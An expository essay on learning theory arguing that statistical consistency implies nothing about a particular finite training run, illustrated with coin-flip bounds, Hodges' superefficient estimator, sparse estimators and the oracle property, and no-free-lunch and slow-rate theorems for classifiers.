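# Why statistical consistency licenses no conclusion about any particular finite training run

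## What consistency, uniform convergence and finite-sample bounds each promise

A statistical method is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1922, and statisticians still often require it before they take a method seriously. Consistency describes an endless sequence of ever larger data sets, but anyone who trains a model has one data set of one size and gets one model from it. Nothing about that model follows from consistency alone, and the proof takes only a few lines. It first requires definitions of "consistency", "uniform convergence" and "finite-sample bound", which are guarantees of very different strength.

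A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, its bias. Someone flips it n times and reports the share of heads as an estimate of p. The data distribution is the process that generates the data, here the coin with its fixed p. The learning rule, which statisticians call an estimator, is to report the share of heads, and it turns a record of any number of flips into a number. The estimate is the number the rule gives for one record, say 0.61. The error is the distance between the estimate and p.

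In machine learning, the learning rule is the whole training procedure, its output on one data set is a trained model, and the error is usually the share of fresh examples from the same source that the model gets wrong. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning algorithm as an infinite sequence of functions, one for each sample size. A training run uses one of those functions.

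### The order of the quantifiers

Under all three guarantees, once the sample size n reaches some threshold N, the error exceeds a tolerance ε with probability at most δ. The guarantees differ in what N may depend on.

| Guarantee | Form |
|---|---|
| Pointwise consistency | For every ε, δ and distribution P, there is an N that works for P |
| Uniform consistency | For every ε and δ, there is an N that works for every P in the class |
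| Finite-sample bound | For every ε and δ, this formula gives an N that works for every P in the class |

Under pointwise consistency, the sample size N needed for a given accuracy depends on the distribution P that generated the data. Since P is unknown, we can't determine N. Uniform consistency is much stronger because one N must work for every distribution in the class. But its definition only requires that such an N exist, whereas a finite-sample bound gives a value for it.

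For the coin, the number of flips needed comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. After n flips, the probability that the share of heads misses p by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), whatever p is. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, that is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 flips after rounding up. With only 100 flips, the bound on the probability of missing by more than 0.05 is 121%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no probability can exceed 100%. The law of large numbers guarantees that the share of heads converges to p, but *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) points out that it gives no information about the gap at any particular sample size.

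The coin also shows how a rule can be pointwise consistent without being uniformly consistent. Suppose the question is now "is this coin exactly fair?" and the rule answers "fair" whenever the share of heads is within 1/∛n of one half. That margin is 0.1 at a thousand flips, 0.01 at a million and 0.001 at a billion. It shrinks slowly enough that a fair coin's share of heads eventually stays inside it, while any biased coin's eventually stays outside, so the rule is consistent for every coin. Yet at a million flips the rule will almost always call a coin with p = 0.501 fair, and it only starts to get that coin right at around a billion. With p = 0.5001 it takes about a trillion. For any N, some biased coin is so close to fair that the rule will probably still call it fair after N flips. No other rule avoids this problem, because at any fixed n a fair coin and a sufficiently slightly biased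 one produce practically the same records.

A similar problem arises in inferring causes from purely observational data. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, note that standard algorithms for this are pointwise consistent under the field's usual assumptions. But when the time order of events is unknown, no informative test is uniformly consistent under those assumptions, because any distribution in which an effect has one size is arbitrarily close to another in which it has a different size. Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency by assuming that the correlations the causal structure produces in the data all exceed some fixed positive number. The equivalent assumption for the coin would be that it is either fair or off by at least 0.01.

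The guarantee depends on that assumption, which the data cannot test. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) criticise their whole field on this point in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, arguing that uniform consistency needs further untestable assumptions, while pointwise consistency is easy to get but does not prevent poor behaviour at finite sample sizes.

The weaker guarantee does have an advantage, because in practice the data source usually stays fixed while the data set grows. A uniform guarantee has to cover the worst distribution at each n, and that distribution may differ between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000. Bousquet and colleagues therefore prefer to study the learning curve, the plot of error against n for one fixed distribution. A uniform bound captures only the upper envelope of these curves, and the envelope can fall as slowly as 1/n even when every curve falls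 exponentially.

Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, draw the same contrast for a seller who must set a price from a sample of what buyers would pay. They attribute the difference to "the order of the quantifiers". They give a pricing rule whose revenue converges to the best possible for every distribution of buyers, but note that this result implies no rate of convergence. For some problems, no rule can have a guaranteed rate. The per-distribution view is more realistic but harder to use, because its constants depend on the distribution, which the seller does not know.

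### Uniform over what?

So far, "uniform" has meant uniform over distributions. Learning theorists also use it to mean uniform over hypotheses, the candidate models that a learning rule might output. Uniform convergence over hypotheses means that training error is close to true error for all the candidates at once. The textbook definition in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David requires both kinds of uniformity, with one sample size that works for every hypothesis and every distribution. Because the word can refer to either kind or both, it helps to check which meaning a writer intends.

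Hypotheses need this treatment because training selects among them. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before seeing the data. *Lecture 25* (Nowak, 2011) warns against applying it directly to the trained model. That model depends on the same data used to measure its error, so the measured error is no longer a simple average of independent observations.

Suppose a million candidate classifiers each label examples by tossing a fair coin, so every one has a true error of 50%. On 738 examples, most will have a measured error close to 50%. But training keeps the candidate with the lowest measured error, which will typically be about 41%. The bound fails for the candidate that training selects, even though it holds for each candidate considered separately.

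The union bound fixes this by capping the probability that at least one of several bad events happens at the sum of their probabilities. With a million hypotheses, the probability that any of them has a measured error more than ε away from its true error is at most 1,000,000 × 2·exp(−2nε²). Because n is in the exponent, the extra factor of a million raises the required sample size only to ln(2 × 1,000,000/0.05)/0.005, or 3,501 examples, less than five times the figure for a single hypothesis. At that size, the luckiest guesser typically has a measured error of about 46%, which is within the tolerance.

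Guaranteeing that the selected model is within 0.05 of the best candidate requires more data. Measurement error can make the selected model look better than it is and the best candidate look worse, so each measurement must be accurate to within 0.025. Halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed, to about 14,000 examples. The requirement also grows with the number of candidates. If each parameter of a model is a 64-bit number, the same formula gives nearly 9,000 examples per parameter even at a tolerance of 0.05, which is why bounds for real networks need other methods.

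### A consistent rule that returns nonsense

For any consistent learning rule A, we can build a second rule B that ignores the data whenever there are a trillion examples or fewer. In that case B returns a useless answer, such as the estimate 0.9 for every coin or a network with random weights. On any larger data set, B does exactly what A does.

B is consistent. Because A is consistent, for any tolerance ε, failure probability δ and distribution P, there is an N such that A's error exceeds ε with probability at most δ whenever n ≥ N. B gives the same output as A whenever n is greater than a trillion. So for every n that is at least N and greater than a trillion, B's error also exceeds ε with probability at most δ, which is all that consistency requires.

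For any sample size, some consistent rule returns garbage at that size, so consistency alone tells us nothing about what a rule returns there. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, gives the example of an estimator that equals 42 for every n below ten billion and equals a standard estimate thereafter. Geyer also quotes Lucien Le Cam, a leading figure in modern asymptotic statistics, who wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

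The proof also works for uniform consistency. If A's threshold N works for every distribution in the class, so does N′. Moving from pointwise to uniform consistency therefore doesn't rule out garbage at a particular n until somebody works out N. A finite-sample bound does rule it out, since B violates Hoeffding's bound at 738 flips for any coin whose bias is not close to 0.9.

Nobody would use B, because anyone who reads its definition can see that it throws the data away. This is knowledge about how B behaves at finite n, and it does not come from the convergence theorem, which applies to both A and B. A may well deserve more trust than B at the sample size in hand, but the reason has to be something other than consistency, which they share. For a procedure as opaque as training a large neural network, nobody can work out the finite-sample behavior by reading the definition, so any premise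 about that behavior has to come from somewhere else.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a natural rule, called Memorize, that shows the same gap. It stores the training examples, answers with the majority label for any item it has seen, and gives a fixed default label for any other item. It does not generalise at all, but it is consistent whenever the possible items can be put in a numbered list, because with enough data almost everything that turns up will have turned up before. They also show that it is easy to make a learner consistent by running any method that comes with a bound on its own error and falling back on Memorize when the bound is poor. They conclude that it may be unwise to prefer one algorithm over another just because it is consistent.

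Kugler and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared two methods for recovering a causal graph, using simulated data with 50 variables and 1,000 samples. DirectLiNGAM can in principle recover the whole graph, and the data met its assumptions. FLOP can only narrow the graph down to a set of equivalent candidates, from which they picked one at random. FLOP was more accurate on random graphs, while DirectLiNGAM was more accurate on chain-shaped graphs, where the set of equivalent candidates is larger. The theory of what each method can ultimately recover would not have predicted FLOP's advantage on random graphs.

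Geyer emphasizes that asymptotic theory often works, but the evidence that it works comes from simulation. In one of Geyer's examples, researchers estimate the heritability of a trait from measurements on related individuals. With 500 individuals, the usual large-sample approximation was not yet good enough, and the estimate needed a correction for bias, which Geyer computed by simulating many data sets from the fitted model. With 2,000 individuals, the problem was gone and simulation could not improve on the approximation. The same limit theorem applies in both cases, so it took a check at the actual sample size to tell them apart.

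### What 95% refers to

A finite-sample bound covers the actual sample size, but it is a guarantee about the learning rule, so applying it to the one model obtained takes some care.

Suppose the 738 flips give a share of heads of 0.61. The 95% in Hoeffding's inequality refers to repeated draws of data. If a great many people each flipped this coin 738 times, at least 95% of them would get a share within 0.05 of p. The person who got 0.61 may or may not be one of them, so the inequality does not imply that p lies between 0.56 and 0.66 with probability 95%. In machine learning, the unlucky cases are training sets that happen to be unrepresentative of their source. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the extreme case, a training set that contains the same example over and over.

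*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how a procedure's success rate can differ from the confidence warranted in a particular result. The procedure estimates the mean of a continuous population by drawing two numbers from it independently. If the first is larger, it reports an interval containing all real numbers; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The interval contains the mean half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But once the numbers are drawn, nobody should be 50% sure of the result, because it is then certainly right or certainly wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, asked in 1937 whether the stated probability applies to the particular interval already computed, and replied that "the answer is obviously in the negative".

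The confidence level supports a policy. Someone who announces "p is within 0.05 of my estimate" after every batch of 738 flips will be wrong at most 5% of the time in the long run. Assigning a probability to the claim in a single case requires a prior, a judgement of how plausible the various values of p were beforehand. This distinction matters more for a trained model than for a coin, because people can examine the model, whereas they can seldom tell from a record of flips whether it is one of the unlucky ones. If the model fails nine of its first ten test questions, a 95% guarantee computed before training gives little reason to trust it.

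Once training has finished, the model is fixed, and we can measure its error on examples that played no part in training. Because there is now only one hypothesis, 738 such examples from the same source are enough to put the measured error within 0.05 of the true error, at 95% confidence. The 95% still refers to repeated draws, now of test examples, but the error is that of this particular model. The calculation does not depend on whether the training procedure was consistent.

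### Data, training time and model size

The mathematician chooses the infinite sequence in a consistency theorem. The blog post *Nine and sixty ways* (2022) notes that actual data exist for only one n in that sequence, and that the limit is relevant only if someone has chosen the sequence sensibly. Geyer asks how a study of school districts in Minnesota could grow to infinite size, and whether it would add districts from neighbouring states and then from parts of Canada. For a trained model, at least three things could grow (the data, the training time and the size of the model), and a theorem about one of them does not carry over to the others.

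Nowak has an example in which data and model size pull against each other. A histogram classifier divides the space of inputs into m boxes and gives every box the majority label of the training examples that fall into it. Under some assumptions about how the examples are spread and how complicated the true boundary between the classes is, its expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at most

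C₀·√(m/n) + C₂·m^(−1/d),

where d is the number of input features and C₀ and C₂ are constants. The term with √(m/n) is the price of estimating m labels from n examples. The term with m^(−1/d) is the price of approximating a smooth boundary with boxes. Let the data grow while m stays fixed, and the bound settles at the cost of the boxes, which no amount of data removes. Let m grow while the data stay fixed, and the estimation term grows until the bound is vacuous.

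The bound goes to zero only if the number of boxes, m, and the number of training examples, n, grow together at a suitable rate. The best choice is m = n^(d/(d+2)), which leaves an excess error proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten features, halving that error takes 4,096 times as much data. The histogram rule's excess error therefore vanishes in the limit if m grows suitably with n, but the bound doesn't support that conclusion otherwise. In particular, it doesn't support it for a histogram with a fixed number of boxes, however much data there is.

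A finite-sample bound limits the number of examples needed, not the training time. By the formula in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, about 400,000 examples, a modest number today, are enough to learn the class of all programs of at most 1,000 bits to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. But the guarantee covers only the program that best fits the data. Finding it by exhaustive search means trying 2^1000 programs, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so nobody will ever complete that search.

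Neural networks raise the same issue in a milder form, since engineers adjust the weights step by step and stop at some point. A proof about the network that best fits the training data does not cover the network at step 100,000. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) proves its result for networks whose training stops early, so more training does not always bring a network closer to the one the theory covers.

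## Hodges' estimator: consistent, yet far off at a given sample size

In 1951 the statistician Joseph Hodges presented in lectures a rule that looks better than the sample mean in the limit but can be far worse at the sample size you actually have. This rule is more tempting than one that ignores its first trillion observations, which nobody would use.

Hodges' estimator estimates the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n independent observations. The usual estimator is the sample mean, whose standard error, or typical distance from θ, is 1/√n. Hodges' estimator equals the sample mean unless the sample mean's absolute value is below n^(−1/4), in which case it equals zero.

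To compare the two at different sample sizes, statisticians multiply the average squared error by n. For the sample mean, this scaled squared error is exactly 1 for every n and θ. If θ is not zero, the cut-off in Hodges' rule eventually shrinks well below the size of θ as n grows. The rule then almost always returns the sample mean, so its scaled squared error tends to 1. If θ is zero, the sample mean almost always falls inside the cut-off when n is large, because the cut-off is n^(1/4) standard errors wide, which is ten standard errors at n = 10,000. The rule then returns exactly zero, the correct value, and its scaled squared error tends to 0. In the limit, Hodges' rule is therefore as good as the sample mean at every θ and better at θ = 0.

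Statisticians call such an estimator superefficient. Fisher had asserted in the 1920s that no estimator could have a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the data most probable and, for a normal mean, gives the sample mean. Vovk's *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (2009) quotes Harold Hotelling's 1930 objection to Fisher that someone who knew the true value could devise an estimator with arbitrarily small variance, and someone who didn't know it might happen to adopt the same one. An estimator that always gives 3 has no variance, but it is inconsistent unless the true value is 3. Hodges' estimator is consistent at every value, though it has its advantage at only one. Stigler's *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2008) calls it a "nasty, ugly little fact", after a quip by Thomas Henry Huxley.

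### One true mean, growing samples

With n = 10,000 and a true mean of 0.05, the standard error is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.1. The rule reports a nonzero value only if the sample mean lands at least five standard errors above the true mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million samples. So it almost always reports zero, an error of 0.05, or five standard errors. Its squared error multiplied by n is then 10,000 × 0.05² = 25, compared with 1 on average for the sample mean.

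More data makes the comparison worse for a long time. For the same true mean of 0.05:

| n | Cut-off | Chance that the rule reports zero | Scaled squared error (sample mean: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 99.6% | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | over 99.9999% | 25 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 97.6% | 244 |
| 160,000 | 0.050 | 50% | 200 |
| 300,000 | 0.043 | 0.003% | 1.03 |

With 100 observations the rule is more accurate than the sample mean, because zero is a good guess when the standard error is twice the true mean. As the sample grows, the rule keeps returning zero while the sample mean approaches the true value of 0.05. The rule begins to improve only near n = 160,000, where the cut-off has fallen to 0.05, and by 300,000 it is practically as good as the sample mean.

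The estimator recovers near n = 1/θ⁴, so nobody can work out when without knowing θ. For a true mean of 0.01, recovery takes about 100 million observations. If an analyst with 10,000 observations saw a sample mean of about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.01, they would rightly distrust an estimate of zero. That judgement would rest on the exact distribution of the sample mean at n = 10,000, not on the limiting behaviour of Hodges' estimator.

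### A fast rate that holds only pointwise

The true mean that gives the rule its largest scaled squared error depends on the sample size. At n = 10,000 it is about 0.088, and the error is about 69. At n = 1,000,000 it is about 0.030, and the error is about 860. The worst-case error grows without bound, because when the true mean is half the cut-off and n is large, the rule almost surely returns zero, and its scaled squared error is n × (n^(−1/4)/2)² = √n/4.

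A limit taken at one fixed θ does not show this, because the bad region around the cut-off moves towards zero as n grows and eventually passes any fixed nonzero θ. The peak also gets higher. Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, computed exact figures for a milder version of the rule, which halves small sample means instead of replacing them with zero. Even with this version, the peak rises from 2.5 at n = 100 to 6.0 at n = 1,000.

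Hodges' rule is nevertheless uniformly consistent. Its estimate never differs from the sample mean by more than the cut-off, n^(−1/4), so its error is at most n^(−1/4) plus the sample mean's error, whatever θ is. At the worst value of θ, its root-mean-square error falls from 0.083 at n = 10,000 to 0.029 at n = 1,000,000, while the sample mean's falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

A rate of convergence, like consistency, can hold pointwise without holding uniformly. For each fixed θ, the error of Hodges' rule eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but if one sample size has to serve for every θ, the error is only guaranteed to shrink like n^(−1/4). To get within 0.01 of the truth at 95% confidence, whatever the truth is, the sample mean needs 38,416 observations and Hodges' rule needs more than 100 million.

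### How statisticians drew the lesson

Le Cam, who first published Hodges' example in 1953, also proved the main results about it. One is that, under standard conditions, an estimator can be superefficient only on a set of true values with total length zero. According to Vovk, Jacob Wolfowitz found that Le Cam's original proof was wrong, and Le Cam and Raghu Raj Bahadur later published correct proofs.

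The rarity of superefficiency offers limited reassurance when the sample is finite. At n = 10,000, Hodges' estimator beats the sample mean only when the true mean is within about 0.01 of zero, and it does worse whenever the true mean is between about 0.01 and 0.13 away from zero. Le Cam's other result shows that a superefficient estimator performs poorly near the point where it gains, in a neighbourhood that shrinks as n grows.

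Some statisticians tried to save Fisher's claim by restricting which estimators it covered. Wolfowitz compared this to becoming the chess champion of a town by declaring the better players ineligible. The approach that Vovk considers perhaps dominant today builds on Le Cam's second result. It judges an estimator at a given true value by its worst performance at that value and neighbouring ones. Jaroslav Hájek proved its central theorem, which restores Fisher's bound for large samples under this measure. He also warned in 1971 that a non-uniform limit may have features "not even approximately true for any finite n".

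### The return of Hodges' estimator

Hájek's warning became relevant again with methods for regressions with many candidate variables, some of which have no effect. A sparse estimator sets the coefficients of the irrelevant variables to exactly zero, with probability approaching one as the data grow. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed such a method, SCAD, in 2001 and promoted its "oracle property", meaning that in the limit it estimates the nonzero coefficients as accurately as if an oracle had revealed which ones were zero. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, describe a rapid growth in papers extending the property to other methods and models.

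Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, pointed out that Hodges' rule also has the oracle property. They proved that the worst-case scaled squared error of every sparse estimator grows without bound as n grows, while that of ordinary least squares stays bounded. The reason is easiest to see for rules with a cut-off, which can set true zeros to zero with probability approaching one only if the cut-off, measured in standard errors, grows without limit. Any effect that is a fixed number of standard errors from zero then eventually falls below the cut-off, and the rule sets it to zero.

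Leeb and Pötscher also measured the problem in simulations with eight variables. They first reproduced SCAD's good performance at the one set of true coefficients Fan and Li had tested, where five of the eight were exactly zero, then moved those five gradually away from zero. In the worst case they found, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares at n = 60 and about three times at n = 960. SCAD did well when each coefficient was either very close to zero or quite large, and poorly in between, where it is hard to tell from the data whether a coefficient is zero.

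Wu and Zhou conclude that simulations can support either side of this dispute, depending on the true values the researcher picks. They add that when maximum likelihood or least squares is available, no rigorous theory shows that estimators with the oracle property are better at a fixed sample size.

The same problem affects the common practice of choosing a model and then estimating its parameters as if the choice had been certain. Hodges' rule is a simple case, because it checks whether the mean could be zero and, if so, adopts the model in which it is. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that the selection step has no effect on later inference asymptotically. The idea seems plausible because a consistent selection method picks the right model with probability approaching one. As a result, the final estimator has the same limiting distribution as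 one computed from the true model, for any fixed true parameter. In Deistler's *The ET Interview* (2024), Pötscher grants that this result is mathematically correct but calls it "totally misleading".

*Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), also by Leeb and Pötscher, shows that even a large sample does not guarantee a good estimate of how the final estimator's errors are distributed, so the analyst cannot reliably measure the damage from the same data. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* finds that the adaptive LASSO, another popular sparse method, also has a uniform rate slower than 1/√n when researchers tune it to select the right variables consistently.

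### What a minimum signal adds

These estimators have an advantage when few coefficients are nonzero. If 10 of 1,000 coefficients are nonzero and each coefficient has one noisy measurement with variance σ², reporting all the measurements gives an expected total squared error of 1,000σ². Someone who knew which ten were nonzero could set the rest to zero and reduce the error to 10σ². *The costs and benefits of uniformly valid causal inference* (2021) notes that superefficient estimators have a smaller limiting variance when the simpler model is true, but that their limiting distribution is valid only pointwise.

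Leeb and Pötscher object to justifying shrinkage towards zero by the oracle property, though they expect shrinkage itself to help when a model has many parameters relative to the data. When they ran SCAD with Fan and Li's original tuning range, which does not meet the conditions for sparsity, its worst-case error was still about twice that of least squares but no longer grew with n.

Vos blames the criterion instead of the estimator. The version of Hodges' rule that halves small sample means loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the sample mean from the reported number. But this doesn't help someone who uses the reported number as the estimate.

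A better defence appeals to what is known about the true value. Vovk finds judging an estimator by the nearby value where it does worst convincing when prior expectations are spread out, but less so when one value is special. For example, zero may mean that two treatments work equally well. If a statistician thinks it quite likely that this is exactly true, good performance at zero counts for more.

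Theorists often make the defence precise with a minimum-signal or "beta-min" condition. *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (2021) defines it as a requirement that every nonzero coefficient have absolute value greater than some a, which rules out nonzero coefficients close to zero. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) derives smaller worst-case errors for a given a, and recovers the usual, larger figure by taking the worst case over all a.

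Suppose that θ is either zero or at least 0.05 in size. At n = 300,000, the scaled squared error of Hodges' rule is then practically zero if θ is zero and at most about 1.03 otherwise. This is a uniform finite-sample guarantee, which makes the rule clearly preferable to the sample mean if zero is a serious possibility. But the 0.05 bound, like the minimum correlation that Zhang and Spirtes assume, has to come from knowledge of the subject, not from the data. If the bound is wrong and θ is 0.04, the scaled squared error at that sample size is about 450.

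## Classifiers that always converge but at no guaranteed speed

Hodges' estimator works within a known model, so anyone can compute its error for any sample size and true mean. People who train a classifier, a rule that assigns labels to items, rarely know this much about their data. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some classifiers still approach the best possible error for every distribution. But no classifier converges at a rate that holds for every distribution, even if the rate's constant can depend on the distribution.

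### Stone's theorem

Suppose a hospital predicts from test results whether patients have a disease. If 10% of the patients with a certain set of results have it, the best prediction for them is "healthy", which is wrong 10% of the time. The average of these unavoidable errors over all patients is the Bayes error, the lowest error possible even with full knowledge of the distribution. A learning rule is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its error averaged over possible training sets tends to the Bayes error as the training set grows.

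The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels a new item by majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. Stone proved that the rule is universally consistent if k grows without limit but k/n tends to zero, as with k = √n. The growing k averages out noise in the labels, and the shrinking k/n brings the neighbours closer to the item. This was the first proof of universal consistency for any rule, and it "stunned the nonparametric community", according to *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996).

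It can take a huge number of examples before the neighbours are close. Suppose each item has 100 features, spread evenly and independently over their ranges. With a million examples and k = 1,000, the neighbours are 0.1% of the data. A cube that holds 0.1% of the data has sides 93% as long as each feature's full range, so even the nearest neighbours are hardly near. With k = √n, it would take 10^200 examples to shrink the sides to a tenth of the range.

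### Memorising random labels

The error is easier to calculate for the Memorize rule, which stores the training examples and gives a default label to anything new. Suppose there are K possible items, all equally likely, and someone has tossed a fair coin once for each item to fix its label. The labels never change after that, so the Bayes error is zero. After n examples, the next item is one the learner has not seen with probability (1 − 1/K)^n. On average it gets half of these wrong, so its expected error is

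½ · (1 − 1/K)^n.

This error tends to zero for every K as the number of examples grows. But with a million examples and K = 100 million, it is about 0.495, barely better than guessing. Reducing it to 5% takes about 230 million examples, and ten times as many if K is ten times as large.

A cleverer learner would do no better, because the coin tosses that label the unseen items are independent of the examples. Any prediction about an unseen item is right for half of all labellings, so every learner's expected error, averaged over labellings, is at least ½(1 − 1/K)^n. Some labelling is at least as bad as this average. Since K can be as large as we like, for every learning rule and every n there is a distribution with zero Bayes error on which the rule's expected error is as close to one half as we like. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem. Devroye and colleagues point out that even 100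 million examples cannot guarantee an error within ¼ of the Bayes error for all distributions.

A high average error could come from a few disastrous training sets, so a bound on single runs is also useful. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, derives one by taking twice as many possible items as training examples. At least half the items are then unseen, so for some labelling the expected error is at least ¼. Since the error cannot exceed 1, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For every way of training on a million examples, there is therefore a source with only two million possible items on which a run has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending with an error of 12.5% or more.

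### One bad distribution for all sample sizes

The no-free-lunch theorem allows a different bad distribution for each sample size n. Any learner with a million examples will do badly on a source with 100 million items, but the same source is easy to learn from ten billion examples. Antos and Lugosi (1998) object in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* that such results do not describe how the error on one given problem falls as the data grow. These results do not even exclude a rule whose error falls exponentially for every fixed distribution.

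Antos and Lugosi give an example of this. The task is to learn an unknown finite set of numbers, and the rule classifies a number as a member only if the training examples include it with that label. It errs only on members missing from the examples. There are finitely many members, so the error falls exponentially for every finite set and every distribution of the examples. Yet if the set contains half of 100 million equally likely numbers, the error after a million examples is again 0.495.

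By the slow-rate theorem, no learning rule achieves an excess error of at most c/n on every distribution, even if c can depend on the distribution. The same is true of every other rate. For any learning rule and any sequence a₁, a₂, … that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution, the same for all n, on which the rule's expected error exceeds the Bayes error by more than aₙ for infinitely many n. Thomas Cover proved this in 1968 for sequences such as 1/n^0.01, and Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, extended it to all sequences. In their 1996 book, Devroye and colleagues strengthened "infinitely many n" to "every n" for decreasing sequences that start at 1/16 or below.

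The proof uses an infinite list of items whose probabilities fall so slowly that a good part of the total remains unseen even after many examples. For example, let all the items after the nth have a combined probability of 1/log₂(n + 2). After n examples the learner has seen at most n different items, so the unseen ones have at least this probability, which is 5% at a million examples and 2.5% at a trillion. If a fair coin toss set each item's label, any learner gets half of the unseen items wrong on average. Its expected error is at least 2.5% after a million examples and 1.25% after a trillion, and halving that minimum again takes 10^24 examples. Replacing the logarithm with a function that grows more slowly makes the minimum fall even more slowly.

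This argument shows that for each n some labelling is bad, but not yet that a single labelling is bad for every n. Antos and Lugosi show that the difference matters with another example, in which exactly one whole number, chosen at random, has the label 1. The error averaged over that choice can fall only polynomially in n, but for each particular number it falls exponentially. The average falls more slowly because ever rarer numbers keep it up as n grows.

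Devroye and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the probabilities so that no single unseen item accounts for much of the unseen total. The error is then close to half the unseen probability for almost every labelling, just as the share of heads in many tosses is close to one half. They make the unseen probability at least 8aₙ and show that the error falls below 2aₙ with probability at most e^(−2n). These probabilities sum to less than 16% over all n, so the error of a randomly labelled source has at least an 84% chance of staying at or above 2aₙ at every sample size. Some particular labelling must have at least the same chance, so its expected error is above aₙ at every n.

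Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, contrast this theorem with bounds whose bad distributions vary with n. Fixing the data source guarantees that a universally consistent rule converges on it, but puts no limit on how long that takes, whatever the rule. The contrast therefore matters to anyone who cites a fixed data source as a way around the no-free-lunch theorem.

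### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

The slow-rate theorem allows labels that follow no pattern at all. Learning theorists usually narrow the problem by fixing a class of candidate classifiers and assuming realizability, which here means that the class contains candidates with an error of zero or as close to zero as we like. Bousquet and colleagues worked out how fast each such class can be learned if the constants may depend on the distribution. They call a class learnable at rate R if some rule satisfies

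expected error ≤ C · R(c·n) for all n

on every realizable distribution, where C and c are positive numbers that can differ from one distribution to the next. Apart from trivial classes with one or two candidates, the best rate is always one of three:

- **Exponential**, R(n) = e^(−n). Every finite class has this rate. If the smallest nonzero error among the candidates is ε, a candidate with a nonzero error fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The probability that any such candidate fits them all is at most (1 − ε)^n times the number of candidates.
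- **Linear**, R(n) = 1/n. An example is the class of thresholds on the real line, where every number from some unknown cut-off upwards has the label 1. The n examples leave a gap around the cut-off that typically has a probability of around 1/n.
- **Arbitrarily slow.** The class of all functions can be learned, by Stone's theorem, but by the slow-rate theorem it has no rate.

No class has a best rate of, say, 1/√n. Bousquet and colleagues prove this using infinite games. In one, an opponent names an item each round and the learner chooses its label. The learner wins once no candidate fits all the labels. With thresholds on the real line, the opponent can always name a number in the remaining gap, so the game never ends and the rate cannot be exponential. With thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner can give the first number the label 1, which leaves finitely many cut-offs, so the learner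 is sure to win and the class has an exponential rate.

A second game separates linear from arbitrarily slow rates. The opponent now names one item in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. With thresholds on the real line, the learner wins in the second round by labelling the smaller number 1 and the larger 0, because no threshold fits those labels. If all functions are candidates, every labelling fits one of them, so the learner can never win.

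Even an exponential rate can be useless in practice, because the constants C and c are unknown. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) gives an example. The items come in blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each candidate labels at least half the items in one block 1 and everything else 0. A learner can predict 0 until its data includes an item labeled 1. That item identifies the block and leaves only finitely many candidates, so the class has an exponential rate.

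Now suppose all the data come from the block with 2^27 (about 134 million) items, all equally likely, and about half of them, in no pattern, have the label 1. After a million examples, the learner has seen less than 1% of the items and its error is still about 0.496. For any sample size, there is a larger block on which the error is just as bad. Every learning curve for this class falls exponentially, yet no guarantee holds uniformly over distributions. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) notes that the constants in an exponential rate "may, and must, depend on the distribution", so the complexity of the class is contained in those constants.

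### Best-fitting models, noisy labels and many classes

The rules that achieve the best rates can be elaborate constructions based on these games. In practice, training usually means searching for a candidate that fits the training data as well as possible, which theorists call empirical risk minimisation. Hanneke and Xu found four possible rates for it: exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. Only finite classes have the exponential rate.

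Empirical risk minimisation can be arbitrarily slow in the block example. Suppose every item has the label 0. For any block with at least half its items still unseen, some candidate fits the data perfectly but labels all those unseen items 1. If the probabilities of the blocks decline slowly, the error of a training procedure that picks such candidates can fall as slowly as we like, while the learner that answers 0 by default makes no errors. Hanneke and Xu assume the worst choice among equally good fits. A particular procedure may choose better, but trusting it then requires a reason based on how it chooses, since fitting the data perfectly is not enough.

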